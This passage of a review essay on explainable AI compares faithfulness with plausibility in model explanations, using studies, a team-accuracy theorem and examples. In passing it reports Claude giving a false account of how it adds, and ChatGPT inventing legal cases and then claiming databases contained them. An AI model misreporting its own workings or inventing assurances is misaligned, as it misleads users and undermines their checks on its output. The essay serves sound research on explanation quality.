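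For Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation succeeds if it leaves the reader with a coherent picture of the model, one that further observations don't contradict. They consider faithfulness useful for this but not necessary. By that standard, Claude's false story about carrying the 1 would succeed with anyone who checked it only against simple sums. Jacovi and colleagues accept that coherence depends on how hard people look for contradictions, and they leave society or regulators to decide how hard people should look.

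Explaining programs in terms designed for people can also give people false beliefs about those programs. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which both AI students and laypeople attributed human-like thinking to programs, and did so more when the explanation was in ordinary language.

### From explanation to understanding, or not

Sevastjanova and El-Assady set three conditions for a successful explanation. It must be accurate about the model, it must be complete, and it must take account of what the reader already believes about language. They trace what happens when an explanation does or doesn't meet these conditions in a decision tree, which has five branches:

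| Explanation | Reader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | Already expected it | Understanding |
| Accurate and complete | Is surprised and changes their mind | Understanding |
| Accurate and complete | Is surprised and won't change their mind | False rationalisation |
| Inaccurate | Believes it and changes their mind | False rationalisation |
| Inaccurate | Doubts it | No understanding |

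An accurate explanation of the classifier that depends on Morgan Freeman's name would mark the name. A reader who knows that classifiers often pick up on names will understand it at once. A reader who expected the classifier to weigh praise can also understand it by giving up that belief. A reader who won't give it up may decide that the name must stand for praise of the acting, which is a false rationalisation. If the explanation inaccurately marks "great movie" instead, a reader who had suspected the name may drop a correct suspicion. The explanation does less harm to a reader who stays sceptical, but that reader still learns nothing about the classifier.

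The tree has no branch for an inaccurate explanation that matches what the reader already believes. The reader has no reason to doubt such an explanation and becomes more confident in a false belief. The omission matters because a method that maximises agreement with human expectations will produce this case whenever the model doesn't work as people expect.

The demand for completeness is hard to reconcile with Miller's finding that people want only one or two causes. Sevastjanova and El-Assady concede that complete explanations are difficult and sometimes impossible to produce, and that incomplete ones can lead to partial understanding, rationalisation or nothing. A printout of all the model's calculations would be complete but useless. Requiring completeness is more reasonable for one contrast at a time, so that an explanation of "negative rather than positive" has to include everything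 that made the model choose one label over the other.

An explanation can take account of readers' beliefs without agreeing with them. Sevastjanova and El-Assady want explanations to use familiar language and show clearly where the model differs from what the reader expects. They also suggest asking readers questions as they read and changing the explanation if the answers show a misunderstanding. Their proposal to add explanations in human-like prose is riskier, given that GPT-4's explanations made volunteers much more confident but hardly better at predicting its answers.

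### The ethical case against plausibility

Several guides to evaluating explanations treat plausibility as a requirement. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it necessary for every purpose. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible for people to understand it, and that they must understand it for it to be useful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists agreement with human expectations among the properties an explanation should have.

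Jacovi and Goldberg consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People ask for an explanation because they want to understand a decision, but a plausible explanation persuades them whether or not the model is right. A system designed for plausibility therefore serves a goal its users don't share, and when the model is wrong, the result is closer to a lie than to an innocent mistake.

Miller sees the same difference in goals but is less worried by it. If the aim is to win a person's trust, persuading them that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. An explanation that is less likely to be true but more convincing might lead them to do something that benefits them.

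That defence works only if somebody already knows that the decision is correct. When the model might be wrong, the person reading the explanation is often the last check on it, and a convincing false explanation removes that check. In a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, misleading explanations increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

The ethical argument applies only to rewarding explanations for being plausible. A faithful explanation will usually sound sensible anyway if the model reasons sensibly. Jacovi and Goldberg want the explanation to make the model's steps clear and leave the reader to decide whether those steps are plausible. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) keeps plausibility in its scoring rubric so that evaluators can mark down a justification with implausible evidence, but notes the concern that such a criterion might encourage deception.

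### Plausible explanations of wrong answers

Plausibility is also a very common test. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with quantitative tests, 68 measured plausibility, more than measured any of the other eleven criteria in the review.

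Some argue that readers can understand an explanation without finding its evidence plausible. In their counterexample, an image classifier labels an insect a bee rather than a fly because there is a flower in the picture. A coloured patch over the flower puzzles people. Adding text that names the flower makes the classifier's reasoning clear, though nobody would accept a flower as proof that the insect is a bee. This is a good reply to the claim that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, at least if "plausible" means citing the evidence a person would cite.

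Their argument that plausibility can't indicate faithfulness is weaker. It relies on the two scores being independent once the explanation is fixed, because one depends on human judgment and the other on the model. But researchers compare different explanations, and two scores that both depend on the explanation can rise and fall together across them. Two thermometers in the same room, for example, are independent once the temperature is fixed, yet you can predict one reading from the other very well as the temperature changes. Experiments are needed to find out whether plausibility goes with faithfulness, and in the ERASER comparison on film reviews it didn't.

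Their most useful argument concerns people who make decisions with a model's help. Let a_H be the person's accuracy alone and a_M the model's. In each case the person either adopts the model's answer or keeps their own. If explanations convince the person with the same probability θ regardless of who is right, then

team accuracy = θ a_M + (1 − θ) a_H

This is a weighted average, so the team can't do better than its better member. Jin and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. To beat both members, the explanations must be convincing more often when the model is right (probability r) than when it is wrong (probability w). If the person and the model make mistakes independently,

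team accuracy = a_M [r + (1 − r) a_H] + (1 − a_M)(1 − w) a_H

Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time and a model 80 percent. If the model's explanations convince the person 90 percent of the time, whether or not the model is right, the team is right 79 percent of the time. If explanations still convince the person 90 percent of the time when the model is right but only 40 percent when it is wrong, the team's accuracy rises to 86 percent. A small difference between the two rates isn't enough. With rates of 90 and 85 percent, the team's accuracy is 79.7 percent, still slightly below the model's alone.

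Jin and colleagues conclude that an explanation's plausibility should depend on whether the model's answer is correct. They call a plausible explanation of a wrong answer misleading, and warn that it may increase trust in that answer but destroy trust in the whole system once the mistake is discovered.

The theorem assumes that acceptance depends only on how plausible the explanation is. In practice, a doctor may rely on a model mainly for diseases the doctor rarely sees. The doctor and model together could then do better than either alone, even if the explanations were equally convincing for right and wrong answers.

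Tracking correctness can also conflict with faithfulness. A classifier might wrongly label a sarcastic review positive because it contains "superb". A faithful explanation would mark "superb", which is plausible even though the label is wrong. A test that penalised this explanation would penalise an accurate account of an understandable mistake. Jin and colleagues assume that explanations are already reasonably faithful before anyone selects them for other qualities. Their advice is sound under that assumption, but some misleading explanations will remain.

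### What a plausible reason earns

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* objects on scientific grounds to treating plausible reasons as explanations. It distinguishes between predicting what people choose, writing a sensible rationale for the choice, and identifying what actually produced it. A language model could do the first two well without doing the third, so success at both doesn't establish that it has identified the source of the choice.

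Suppose a model correctly predicts that someone will refuse a gamble and attributes the refusal to a dislike of losses. A general dislike of risk would explain the refusal equally well. A better test would present the same outcomes as gains instead of losses, which should affect the person's choice much more if they dislike losses in particular. The paper argues that anyone who claims to have explained a decision should state what the explanation is about, use a test of this kind to rule out a model that merely tells a plausible story, and limit the claim to the situations tested.

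The standard also makes sense for a model's explanations of its own output. In this case, the storyteller is another model that explains the same answer. In the swapping test by Mayne and colleagues, such substitutes did nearly as well as the original model.

Defenders of model explanations can reply that people rationalise too. The paper responds that psychologists treat what people say about their reasons as data that need checking, so the comparison is an argument for checking models' explanations as well. Defenders can also reply that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps its user. The paper accepts this for everyday use, but not for science.

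### Reasons for an answer and causes of an answer

Someone who asks a model "Why did you say that?" may want a justification, meaning good reasons to accept the answer, rather than information about the model. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that users mainly need help with decisions, such as whether the output is correct and how to fix it if it isn't. When a model writes a spreadsheet formula, explaining how the formula works is far more useful than explaining how the model produced it.

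Sarkar calls a model's explanations of its own output "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. The model produces the explanation in a separate run, and Sarkar considers it theoretically impossible for the explanation to reflect the earlier run unless the model has access to information about that run. This claim is too strong, because the model that writes the explanation has the same parameters as the one that gave the answer, and it often still has the internal vectors from the earlier text. Models' own explanations also had a slight advantage in the swapping test, which counts against Sarkar's claim.

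A justification is enough when readers can check it themselves, for example by trying a formula on a few cells. The less they can check, the more the causes of the answer matter. Sarkar also describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that legal databases contained them. The lawyers wanted to know about the cases, not the model, but because they relied on its answer, it would have been valuable to know that ChatGPT had produced the cases without looking them up.

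Sarkar suggests that a model asked to explain itself should state that it can't, then give arguments for and against its answer. Giving both sides is sensible, since one-sided arguments shifted people's judgments even on common-sense questions. But a blanket statement that the model can't explain itself would sometimes be too pessimistic.

### Simplification as in science

Science depends on useful falsehoods such as the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that don't attract one another but still predicts the behaviour of ordinary gases well. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) applies this idea to methods such as LIME, which explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, an abstract of the argument, holds that a good explanation puts the people concerned in a position to understand why the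 system made its decision. "When things go well", the simple model can do this by serving as an idealised representation of the complicated one.

The opposing view is that such explanations "must be wrong", a phrase Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, attributes to Cynthia Rudin. Rudin concluded in 2019 that high-stakes decisions shouldn't use opaque models at all. Sullivan replies that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth, but still wants to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

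One way to tell a fair idealisation from a deceptive one is to ask what it distorts. The ideal gas law leaves out forces that make little difference under ordinary conditions, and physicists know that it fails when a gas is close to turning liquid. "The classifier adds up words of praise" could be a fair idealisation of a good sentiment classifier, since it leaves out the information stored at commas but still predicts most of the labels correctly. The same description is deceptive when applied to the classifier that relies on Morgan Freeman's name, because it leaves out what decides the label.

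Claude's account of carrying the 1 falls between these cases. It is good enough for predicting sums, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what kinds of mistakes to expect, because Claude doesn't carry and so can't make carrying errors.

Physicists can use the ideal gas law safely because they know its limits, but readers rarely know the limits of a machine explanation. An explanation from a simple model could at least include how often that model agrees with the original on similar inputs, because without some such information readers can't tell a useful idealisation from a misleading one.

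### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using "match" for different things. Jacovi and Goldberg can consistently defend aligned faithfulness and condemn the pursuit of plausibility, because the two involve different kinds of match. Aligned faithfulness concerns a match in understanding, where readers' assumptions about the model are true. The plausibility scores they criticise mostly measure a match in evidence. Miller also disagrees with Jin and colleagues more in tone than in substance. Both could accept a plain-language explanation that the picture contains a flower and that the classifier links flowers with bees more than with flies.

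Jin and colleagues accept that training a model to use the evidence people use may improve what it learns. But that changes how the model reasons, and doesn't justify preferring explanations that look human.

Some disagreements remain. Miller allows that persuading people may sometimes matter more than giving the true cause, but Jacovi and Goldberg reject that as a goal. Sevastjanova and El-Assady require accuracy, while Jacovi and colleagues ask only for a coherent picture. The two sides would disagree less about accuracy if "accurate" allowed for idealisation and the search for contradictions were thorough.

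Some evidence suggests that people can understand a model even if it doesn't rely on the evidence they would use. In a study by González and colleagues, highlights helped people predict the answers of a model that followed a rule no sensible person would use, though some may have just copied the answers from the highlights.

### What different readers need

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the search for explanations lacks a clear goal until somebody says what it means to understand a model or a decision. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose thinking of understanding as a set of abilities. That makes readers easier to compare, because they need to be able to do different things:

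| Reader | Needs to be able to | Match in vocabulary | Match in evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and fix faults | Helpful, but can learn new terms | A mismatch may reveal a fault |
| Person affected by a decision | Judge and contest it | Essential | A mismatch may be grounds for a complaint |
| Scientist | Find patterns that hold outside the model | Helpful, but may need new terms | A mismatch may be a discovery |

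All three need true beliefs about the model, so an explanation that cites the evidence a person would use doesn't help them if the model used something else.

A developer wants to know whether the model looked at the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, because the remedies differ. A strange explanation is useful for this, but Palikhe and colleagues report from earlier work that it may mean either that the model reasons badly or that the explanation method is poor. Developers can run further tests to find out which, so they can work with rough, technical or incomplete explanations that would mislead other people.

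A loan applicant rejected by a model has fewer options. They need an explanation, in plain words, of why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it. A justification isn't enough, because a bank can give respectable reasons for a refusal that had other causes. Jacovi and Goldberg show how a poor explanation can block a complaint. In their invented example, a classifier labels a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive and highlights only the word "nice". Nobody can then check a claim that the product's sturdiness played no part, because the part of the model that chose the highlight may have used other words too. For a rejected applicant, a simplification is acceptable only if it keeps every factor that would have changed the decision. Even a perfect causal account doesn't settle whether the bank was entitled to use those factors, which is a question of law and fairness.

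Sen and colleagues point out that overlap with human highlights is of little use to a scientist looking for new patterns. The scientist may also need a new word for what the model has found. If an explanation of the pattern helps to predict the model's output on other texts, the model has probably learned the pattern, but the pattern may not exist outside the model. If the model has learned a spurious correlation, a faithful explanation will present that correlation as a finding, so the scientist still has to check for the pattern in data the model never saw.
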